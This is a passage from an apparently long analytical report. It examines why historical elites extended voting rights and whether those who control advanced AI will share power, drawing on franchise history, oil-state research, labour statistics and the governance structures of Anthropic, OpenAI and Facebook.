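|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | Against |
| Middle-class | 100 | 5 | 8 | For |
| Poor | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | Against |

The numbers are invented, but they show how spending can rise and then fall as the electorate gets poorer. An electorate of rich people rejects the sewer, and one with a middle-class majority builds it. One with a poor majority rejects it because poor voters need food first, even though they may need the sewer more than anyone.

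Lizzeri and Persico's prediction therefore holds for the first extensions of the vote and fails for later ones. The share of towns where at least half of men could vote rose from about half before the 1869 reform to about three-quarters after it. An earlier 2018 study by Chapman found that a further democratic reform in 1894 also reduced spending compared with towns that had become democratic sooner. In 2010, Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta reached different results with similar data, which Chapman attributes to their smaller sample.

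Chapman measures what happened after people gained the vote, so the results are weaker evidence about why Parliament gave it to them. MPs may have wrongly expected spending to rise. The data also begin too late to cover the first elected councils of the 1830s. But Chapman doubts that demand for more spending, from either the poor or the middle class, can explain why the vote kept spreading. Rich people who disliked taxes might even have preferred a large extension of the vote to a small one, because poor voters would help them outvote the middle class.

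The same problem could arise if AI controllers gave the public a vote, hoping it would choose more spending on safety. People short of money might reasonably prefer a larger dividend.

### Whether the vote reduced conflict

Fear of revolt is a good reason to extend the vote only if extending it makes people less likely to revolt. Marcucci, Rohner and Saia (2023), in *Ballot or Bullet*, tested whether it does using Britain's 1867 reform. They searched more than 300,000 newspaper articles for words such as "riot" and "disturbance" to record whether each of 184 boroughs had any conflict in each month of 1868 and 1869.

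Two towns could have the same average rent and inequality, but one might happen to have more men just below the old £10 limit for voting. That town would gain more voters for reasons that had little to do with its politics. Marcucci and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of the vote from other local changes.

In an average month, about 24 percent of boroughs had some conflict. The typical increase in the electorate, 89 percent, reduced the chance of conflict by about 12 percentage points, or roughly half. The effect began only around the election of November 1868, when the newly enfranchised could first vote, rather than when the Act passed in 1867.

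Extending the vote also made elections more competitive, and towns with new voters sent more petitions to Parliament. Job advertisements suggest that the average extension raised local economic activity by about 15.5 percent. Public spending did not rise, but the study covers little more than a year after the election, which is probably too short to detect an effect.

These results make the threat explanation more plausible, because a frightened elite could have reduced unrest somewhat by extending the vote. They do not show that the elite acted out of fear. Growth would have benefited even employers and landlords who had never worried about revolution, so an elite that only wanted to get richer could have gained from the same reform. Newspaper reports are also an imperfect record of conflict, although Marcucci and colleagues found that their method matched an existing catalogue of riots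 well.

### How often democracy came by mistake

The studies so far assume that elites chose to share power and try to explain why. In *Democracy by Mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman asks how often they did choose it. He began with 316 cases since 1800 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, then removed 46 that involved no real democratic reform. For each of the other 270, he summarised what historians and witnesses had written and rated how well the evidence fitted each theory, from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". The figures below count only cases rated "probably" or "very probably" yes, and are averaged over the eight definitions.

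| Why rulers chose to share power | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| To end a long deadlock between groups | 16% |
| To prevent revolution by making redistribution believable | 5% |
| To win support against rivals | 5% |
| To motivate people to fight a war | 5% |
| To reduce patronage | 2% |
| At least one of these | 29% |

Mistakes by rulers contributed to 74 percent of cases on average, with a range of 67 to 85 percent depending on the definition. Some of these cases were also deliberate, because the rulers blundered first and then negotiated. Another 23 percent were deliberate and involved no clear mistake, though most of these had causes outside the table, such as foreign occupation or international pressure. In the remaining 3 percent, rulers lost power without choosing to and without making a clear mistake.

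Treisman counts a decision as a mistake if the ruler had another option with a better chance of success. In 1848 King Louis-Philippe of France refused to add even 50,000 or 100,000 voters, and a revolution removed him. General Augusto Pinochet of Chile called a referendum he was sure he would win, and lost. Other rulers started wars they could not win, alienated their own armies or chose successors who turned out to be reformers.

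Popular unrest preceded between 75 and 84 percent of the cases, but only 5 percent passed Treisman's test of the threat explanation. Protesters often overthrew the ruler, and a new government then introduced democracy. Many protests were about electoral fraud or a lost war rather than redistribution. The test is also strict, since it counts frightened rulers only if there is evidence that they meant to commit themselves to redistribution.

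The theories of deliberate choice fit better before 1927, but even then 54 percent of cases fitted none of the five. Some of Treisman's definitions require a large change within three years, so they can miss gradual reforms like Britain's.

A second person classified 14 of the cases from the same sources and found mistakes in 12, the same number as Treisman. That suggests the method is reasonably consistent, but both people knew that the rulers had lost, and mistakes are easy to see in hindsight. Treisman's definition of a mistake also includes sensible decisions based on wrong information. Because the study covers only countries that became more democratic, it cannot show how often rulers made similar mistakes and kept power. Treisman accepts this limit and does not claim to have measured how much mistakes raise the chance of democracy.

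Even if the true share of mistakes is much lower than 74 percent, the finding is discouraging for anyone who expects AI controllers to share power by choice. Many past rulers lost power because they misjudged their popularity or failed to notice a plot. Controllers with better forecasts and surveillance might avoid such errors, unless their staff and AI systems gave them only welcome news.

### Why the tests cannot fully separate fear from gain

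Fear and gain were often both reasons for the same reform. Treisman says Britain's 1884 Act probably fits both the threat and rivalry explanations. Demonstrations in the countryside had alarmed some MPs, and the Liberals expected the new rural voters to help them win elections. If both motives were present, researchers who look for either one will find it.

Reformers like Grey had reasons to exaggerate the danger, and so did their opponents, who could use it to discredit reform. In February 1831 the *Morning Post*, a Tory-leaning newspaper, printed a letter describing Captain Swing, the imaginary leader of the riots, as "a Statesman of the first class" who would use them to bring in universal suffrage. Researchers take many counts of protest from newspapers, so exaggeration can affect those counts as well as the speeches.

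Votes in Parliament are more reliable evidence of MPs' views than speeches, because votes had consequences. Basu and colleagues use them to trace how the elite's views on the franchise changed between 1830 and 1928. But votes don't show MPs' motives, since an MP who feared revolution and one who wanted better sanitation could both vote to extend the franchise.

Financial markets are another source of evidence, since investors lose money if they exaggerate. Aidt and Franck describe a study by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the 1832 reform and fell as soon as it passed. Investors may have thought that reform had prevented a revolution, though they might also have expected better government. John Turner and Wenwen Zhan found that share prices fell in response to the 1867 bill. They take this as evidence against the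 fear explanation, because prices should have risen if investors believed the bill was saving them from revolution.

Some kinds of evidence would separate the motives better, because fear and the hope of better government predict different things.

| Evidence | If the elite acted from fear | If it wanted better government |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains the vote | People who could revolt or lead a revolt | People who would vote for what the elite wants |
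| Reform in calm years | Rare | Common when public services are bad |
| Price of the elite's property when reform becomes more likely in a calm year | Falls | Rises |
| Letters to people who already support reform | Still dwell on the danger | Dwell on waste and bad services |

The best test would compare many similar elites that each controlled who could vote in their own area. Some would face unrest for reasons unrelated to local politics, some would badly need a public good such as clean water, and some would have both problems or neither. If fear was the main motive for reform, reform should be common wherever there was unrest, even where the water was clean. If better government was the main motive, reform should be common wherever the water was bad, even where there was no unrest.

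AI companies could eventually provide a similar comparison, if enough of them had to decide whether to give outsiders binding control. The most useful cases would be companies that agreed without a government threatening them, and companies that refused despite such a threat.

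## Whether people keep leverage once AI can do their work

Earlier elites needed workers and soldiers, and had reason to fear crowds. People outside the elite therefore had leverage, because they could refuse to work or fight, or could resist. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and keep order, those who control it may be able to ignore everyone else.

### The argument that leverage disappears

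For about five thousand years after the first states appeared, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years. A trend that short can reverse, as one did in ancient Greece, where some small states were roughly democratic for a couple of centuries. But other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer, so history alone is a poor guide to whether democracy will last.

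The argument is stronger on causes. Acemoglu and Robinson think industrialisation gave elites less to lose from democracy. Poor farmers could divide up a landed estate, but workers couldn't usefully divide up a car factory, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Owners also gained from tax-funded schools because they needed educated workers. Crowded cities and mass armies made it more dangerous to refuse reform.

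Full automation would remove most of people's leverage. Owners would gain nothing from educating people they did not need to employ, and strikes would no longer hurt them. If most people lived on welfare payments, they would have more reason to vote for redistribution, which would give owners more reason to stop them voting.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. They argue that governments and companies look after people because they bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government that relies on taxes has reason to build schools and courts, since productive citizens pay more, while one that relies on oil can neglect its citizens. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it will not run out and could replace the officials and soldiers whom even oil-rich rulers need.

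One objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that someone must still pay the teacher. If parents have no income and the government gains nothing from educated citizens, nobody with money has a financial reason to fund the school.

People can lose their leverage without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes the influence people use deliberately, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence they have because economies and governments cannot run without them. A government that needs healthy workers has reason to build hospitals even if voters never ask for them. As AI replaces people, they lose this second kind of influence, and the first weakens too. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying, and politicians may come to rely on AI to draft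 and explain the law. People could end up with little influence even if they are richer than ever.

The same process could also weaken those who control AI, because companies and governments that insist on human judgement may lose to rivals that leave decisions to AI. A controller that later wanted to share power might have little left to share.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracy arose and why it lasted. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, and gives more weight to elites' need for soldiers and educated workers. Von Knebel also argues that democracies lasted partly because they outperformed dictatorships. Soviet planners, for example, could not process enough information to run an economy well. AI could remove that handicap, and democracy might then lose its advantage over rival systems. It might also lose its usefulness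 to elites if AI can do the work of soldiers and educated workers. Von Knebel accepts that the evidence is limited, because democracy is recent and many things changed at once.

### Four sources of leverage

These arguments combine several kinds of leverage that AI could affect at different times. People can withhold their labour, taxes or service as soldiers and police, and they can organise to do so together.

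A strike gives workers leverage because it stops production until the employer gives way or replaces them. Suppose a company loses $10 million a day during a strike. If it needs 60 days to hire and train new staff, the strike could cost it $600 million, so it has reason to accept any demand that costs less. If AI could take over in two days, the strike could cost only $20 million. The workers would lose most of their leverage once the company could replace them that quickly, even if it never did.

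Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, while studios still needed them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that the writers made AI a central issue and won protection for their work, though the agreement left open whether studios could train models on that work. Such union efforts still cover only a minority of workers.

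Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, points out that new technology has sometimes made workers more productive and harder to do without. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks the most likely outcome is "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. Those workers would keep their leverage, but they might not use it to help anyone else. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines them joining AI companies' owners in a bloc that defends the industry against the people it has displaced.

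Taxes give people leverage because they are hard to collect without cooperation and because revenue falls when people are out of work. If AI profits replaced wages as the main source of revenue, a government would have more reason to please a few companies than millions of taxpayers. This has not happened yet. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil brings in about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

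Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing their loyalty. With autonomous weapons, a government would need the loyalty of fewer people. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on loyalty could give 10,000 soldiers $100,000 each, or 20 technicians $50 million each. The technicians would also be much easier to choose and watch. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that robot forces would still need maintenance and supplies, so some people could still refuse to help. Democracy can also survive without a mass army, as it did in the United States after conscription ended in 1973.

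Organising is harder if the government knows who the organisers are. Boix explains that good information lets a dictator arrest a few people instead of attacking a crowd, which takes fewer resources and is less likely to cause a backlash. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, and AI makes it much easier to search what they record. Employers can also use AI to divide their workers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that software that sets each worker's pay and monitors their performance individually is breaking up groups that used to bargain together, faster than they can respond. Extreme inequality might make revolt more tempting, as the threat explanation predicts, but that would matter little if police could always find the leaders first.

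### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that do not need their people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

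In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published the best-known challenge to the idea that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Many oil states were dictatorships before anyone found oil there, so comparing them with other countries can wrongly suggest that oil caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its oil income grew.

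Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, which went to governments once they nationalised the industry. If this is right, oil makes a government less dependent on its citizens only when the government receives the money. AI might work the same way. Companies that avoided tax on their AI profits would become more independent, but the government would still need ordinary taxpayers.

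Oil rulers also differ in how they treat people with little leverage. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think the Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Even in Oman, the sultan shared the money without giving up control over decisions.

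When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person, and voters still choose the government. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But most of Norway's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the country has always needed its people to work, so its example cannot show whether the same institutions would survive full automation.

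AI wealth may also be easier to move than oil. Boix expects this to help democracy, because owners who can escape heavy taxes have less reason to fear voters. Von Knebel worries that AI wealth will instead depend on assets that stay in one place, as oil does. Both may be partly right, since a company can copy a model across a border but cannot move a data centre. But voters gain less from a say over taxes when owners can move their wealth out of reach.

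### What people could still refuse

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people who lose their wages will still have the vote, so they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Most theories of the franchise explain why elites gave people the vote, but someone who controlled AI in a democracy would have to take away or get around a right that people already had. Courts, officials and rival parties could resist such an attempt.

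Boix adds that elections push governments to deal with economic shocks, for instance by retraining workers or restricting a technology. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none happened in a country with an average income above $10,000 in 1996 prices. But V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are, has since classed Hungary as an autocracy, although its income was well above that level. The rich democracies in Boix's data also needed most of their people to work, so we cannot tell from them what happens when that need ends.

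Votes can also lose influence while elections continue. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households provided 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. Property rights could weaken too. Many people own no shares, and those who do would keep an income without working but would still depend on courts and police to protect it.

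Jedlička objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as too passive. New machines have often provoked organised resistance, and many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. AI could help them. One union has set up a "digital clubhouse" where scattered workers can get advice and elect representatives without their employer watching. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking they cannot follow themselves, though people could rely on such a system only if its maker could not secretly change whose interests it serves. However, Boix finds little evidence that an earlier technology, the internet, helped opposition movements turn dictatorships into democracies.

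Replacement may also be slow or incomplete. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation removes, although 6 to 16 million workers may have to change occupation. The outcome depends on how fast companies adopt AI, and a ten-year forecast does not rule out full replacement later. Drago and Laine themselves expect fairly gradual change, with several competing AI powers. Slow change would give people time to respond, but they might never see a clear moment to do so.

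AI controllers will also need chips, electricity and land for as long as they run data centres. That gives leverage mainly to chipmakers, power companies, landowners and local councils, but ordinary people have some where they can vote on a project or challenge it in court. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that were delayed or blocked amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Ordinary people's leverage is greatest before construction starts, and it is limited because a company can often build somewhere else.

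### Where things stood in late 2026

American workers received 52.7 percent of what nonfarm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

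Most of this decline happened before today's AI existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business measure stood at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Output per hour should be growing unusually fast if AI is already replacing workers throughout the economy. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, but since late 2019 it has averaged 2.3 percent a year, almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

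Labour's share of income is also a poor measure of leverage. If every American stopped working tomorrow, the country would lose far more than 52.7 percent of its output, because most machines still need people to run them. A few air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income but could ground every airline.

White-collar employment is a better early sign, because current AI is best at office work. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI is only one possible cause, since companies may also have overhired just after the pandemic.

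The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from mass layoffs. If AI is the cause, this makes resistance harder, because people who were never hired have no employer to strike against and no colleagues to organise with.

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Worry gives people leverage only if it changes how they vote, what they buy or what they let companies build near them. The campaigns against data centres suggest that it sometimes does, but many of them are about noise, water and electricity bills, and they do not show that people would vote on the basis of who controls AI.

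### Why timing matters

People who expect to lose their leverage should use it while they have it. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. The same reasoning applies to binding control over AI. Workers who are still hard to replace are like the crowd in the threat explanation, whose power is also temporary.

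The two sides will want different things from such a bargain. In the strike example, a company that expects its possible loss to fall from $600 million to $20 million within three years would rather pay its staff a large bonus now than give them a permanent veto over automation. The staff should prefer the veto because it would last after a strike had stopped being a serious threat, provided they could still enforce it then. AI controllers are therefore likely to offer money when people have the most leverage, and people who accept it may not get another chance to ask for power.

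Some countries have already written the results of bargaining into law. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell employee representatives how an algorithm works if it affects hiring or working conditions. The law gives workers only a right to information, but they got it without first losing their jobs to AI.

People may still wait too long to use their leverage. Those with secure jobs have little reason to strike over something that might happen in five years, and if they lose those jobs, they can no longer strike. Acting early is also risky, because people who do not yet know what AI will do may demand the wrong protections. Rival AI controllers have a reason to make deals early, while none of them knows who will win, but those deals might not include the public.

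### Signs that leverage is falling

The best evidence will come from what happens when people withhold something that AI controllers used to need.

| Source of leverage | What would show it falling |
|---|---|
| Labour | Employers use AI to keep operating through long strikes, and unions win less |
| Taxes | A few AI companies pay a large and growing part of government revenue |
| Soldiers and police | Governments can fight or suppress protests with far fewer people, or with nobody who could refuse an order |
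| Ability to organise | Police regularly detain organisers before protests begin, and people cannot communicate privately |
| Votes | Large, lasting majorities want limits on AI, and governments of every party ignore them without losing office |

Several better-known signs of leverage are ambiguous. Strikes may become rare because workers are content or because they expect to lose, so the results of strikes are more informative than their number. A lack of protests in the capital could mean that the government is popular or that people are afraid to protest. Rising incomes would not show that people have leverage either, since Omanis became much healthier and richer without gaining the power to remove their sultan.

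Different groups may also lose their leverage at different times. Office workers could become replaceable years before electricians or soldiers do, and a government might still depend on its army after it had stopped depending on its taxpayers. The public would then have to rely on the people who were still needed being willing to withhold their cooperation on everyone else's behalf.

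## What AI companies and governments have shared so far

Those who control advanced AI still need investors, skilled staff, customers and governments, so their record shows how they behave while other people have leverage over them. They have given away a great deal of money and access, asked for some advice, and given binding control to a few small groups.

### Income

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November 2026, just after the company went public, which makes the fund's shares worth about $75 billion. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. At the same price,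 the pledged shares are worth roughly $120 billion in total.

No law or regulator seems to have forced Anthropic to share wealth this way, but the gifts don't change who controls the company. The fund's shares carry no votes, and founders who gave away 98 percent of their shares would keep their say over the company's controlling vote.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held, though it had received its present stake only two months before the year ended. Taylor (2026) said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of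 a programme that includes $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation has not set a public deadline for spending the $25 billion.

### Access

OpenAI lets anyone use a version of ChatGPT for free, which helps people who could not pay and brings the company future customers. OpenAI can change the terms or end the free service at any time. Open-weight models are the main exception, since a developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

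Companies also let governments inspect their models. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) notes that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI. Inspectors can find a danger and warn people about it, but these agreements do not let them block a release.

### Advice

In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with those Anthropic already used. Anthropic later added one of the participants' principles, which encouraged respect for the rights of disabled people, to a released model.

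OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways for the public to influence AI. It also asked just over 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult questions, and published the results in August 2025. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some of the passages people disagreed with and left others as they were.

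A well-chosen group of 1,000 people can represent a large public reasonably well. The main weakness of these exercises is that the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, and the participants could not make them do anything. OpenAI's advisers on philanthropy had a more visible effect. According to Taylor, the company's Nonprofit Commission recommended a fund for community organisations, and OpenAI created one. The fund cost money but did not limit what OpenAI could build.

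### Facebook's user votes

Facebook once gave its users a vote that was meant to be binding. In February 2009 it adopted terms of use that seemed to give it permanent rights over people's photos and messages. After an outcry, it restored the old terms and promised users a say in future changes. A vote would bind the company if at least 30 percent of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
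|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms | 665,654 | About 60 million | 74% in favour | Adopted them |
| June 2012, on privacy changes | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% against | Adopted them anyway |
| December 2012, on ending the votes | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% against | Ended them |

Turnout never reached half of 1 percent, so no vote met the threshold to be binding, and Facebook followed the results only when it agreed with them. On the scale used by Ovadya and colleagues, the system appeared to give users binding control but was advisory in practice.

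Facebook had some reason to change its voting system. By 2012, 7,000 comments on a proposed change were enough to trigger a vote, and the company argued that this rewarded the number of comments rather than their quality. A turnout rule can also stop a small, organised group from deciding for a billion people. But Facebook could have lowered the turnout threshold or asked a random sample of users to decide. Instead, it went back to taking comments, which it could ignore.

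### Anthropic's trust and its shares

Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock with very different rights.

| Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits from this class |
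|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| Public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

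The founders would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every ordinary shareholder voted against them. They lose this power only when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders.

The public offering also ended investors' guaranteed place on the board. Before it, one class of investors elected its own director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders now control the vote for all three seats that the trust does not fill.

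Anthropic's stated reason is that pressure from investors could pull it away from its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the company calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A company that puts its mission first may need protection from buyers who care only about price. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner.

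The trust is a check on the founders, though the public has no part in choosing the trustees. Zinner reports that the trustees appoint new members to one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify a board committee, on which Anthropic has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Four of the five trustee positions were filled in October, by a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the US central bank and a physicist. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the mission or make the trust less independent.

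The extent of the trust's power is also unclear. Frazier found nothing in the filing that explicitly requires management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque, and loops notes that the agreement governing it is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders have shared power with it only as long as enough employees want them to.

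On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the Center. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. According to The Next Web, their main charge is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary.

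According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but believes slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. A pause by one company might achieve little if others carried on, but the critics can reply that every company in a race could say the same, and that Anthropic's own progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic's earlier commitment was a promise about its own conduct, so it never gave outsiders the power to order a pause.

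### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would run charitable projects and no longer control the business.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the chief legal officers of those states, had the power to challenge the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to serve, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to act. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work. By then, after pressure from both attorneys general, it had announced that the nonprofit would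 keep control.

The two states dropped their objections to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, compares the result with what came before.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints all directors and can block models on safety grounds |
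| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's say over AGI | AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | None | Only through the powers above |
| Nonprofit's ownership | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The attorneys general stopped OpenAI from carrying out its plan to take away most of the nonprofit's power, but the nonprofit still ended up with less power than it had under the earlier structure.

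The OpenAI foundation still has substantial powers on paper. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, adds that a special share lets the foundation control the board even if it sells its 26 percent stake.

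The same people mostly run both organisations, however. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen oversight. *OpenAI Report Card* counters that the appointment met the minimum in the agreement, about six weeks before the deadline. Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

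OpenAI says its new structure gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave, investors pressured the board, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode still showed that staff and investors can force a board to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make, if the company needs their cooperation.

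### What OpenAI's principles commit it to

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote that either a small handful of companies could hold power over superintelligent AI or people could hold it "in a decentralized way", and called the second outcome much better. In the first principle, Altman promises to give everyone access to AI and to ensure that key decisions are made through "democratic processes" and not only by AI companies.

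OpenAI would be sharing power if it carried out the second promise. But the principles do not specify which decisions are key, who would take part or whether OpenAI would have to accept the result. In the fifth principle, OpenAI reserves the freedom to change its position and promises only to be open about when, how and why it does so. The Decoder points out that Altman focuses on giving people access, which would let OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation.

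OpenAI's 2018 charter has more legal weight, because the attorneys general required the company to use it in carrying out its mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Not For Private Gain cautions that this promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding. Euronews (2026) contrasts a line from the charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", with OpenAI's 2026 emphasis on society adapting to each new level of AI.

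OpenAI's June policy agenda is more specific. In it, OpenAI supports a federal law that would require government evaluations of the most capable models and override state laws on the same risks. Compulsory evaluations would reduce OpenAI's freedom, but would not by themselves let the government block a model. Overriding state laws would give companies a single set of rules, but it would also take power from state legislatures, which have so far done more than Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. The agenda also mentions public wealth funds, which could give people a share of AI profits, but OpenAI says only that it would consider them as part of a larger economic plan.

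### What governments have offered and compelled

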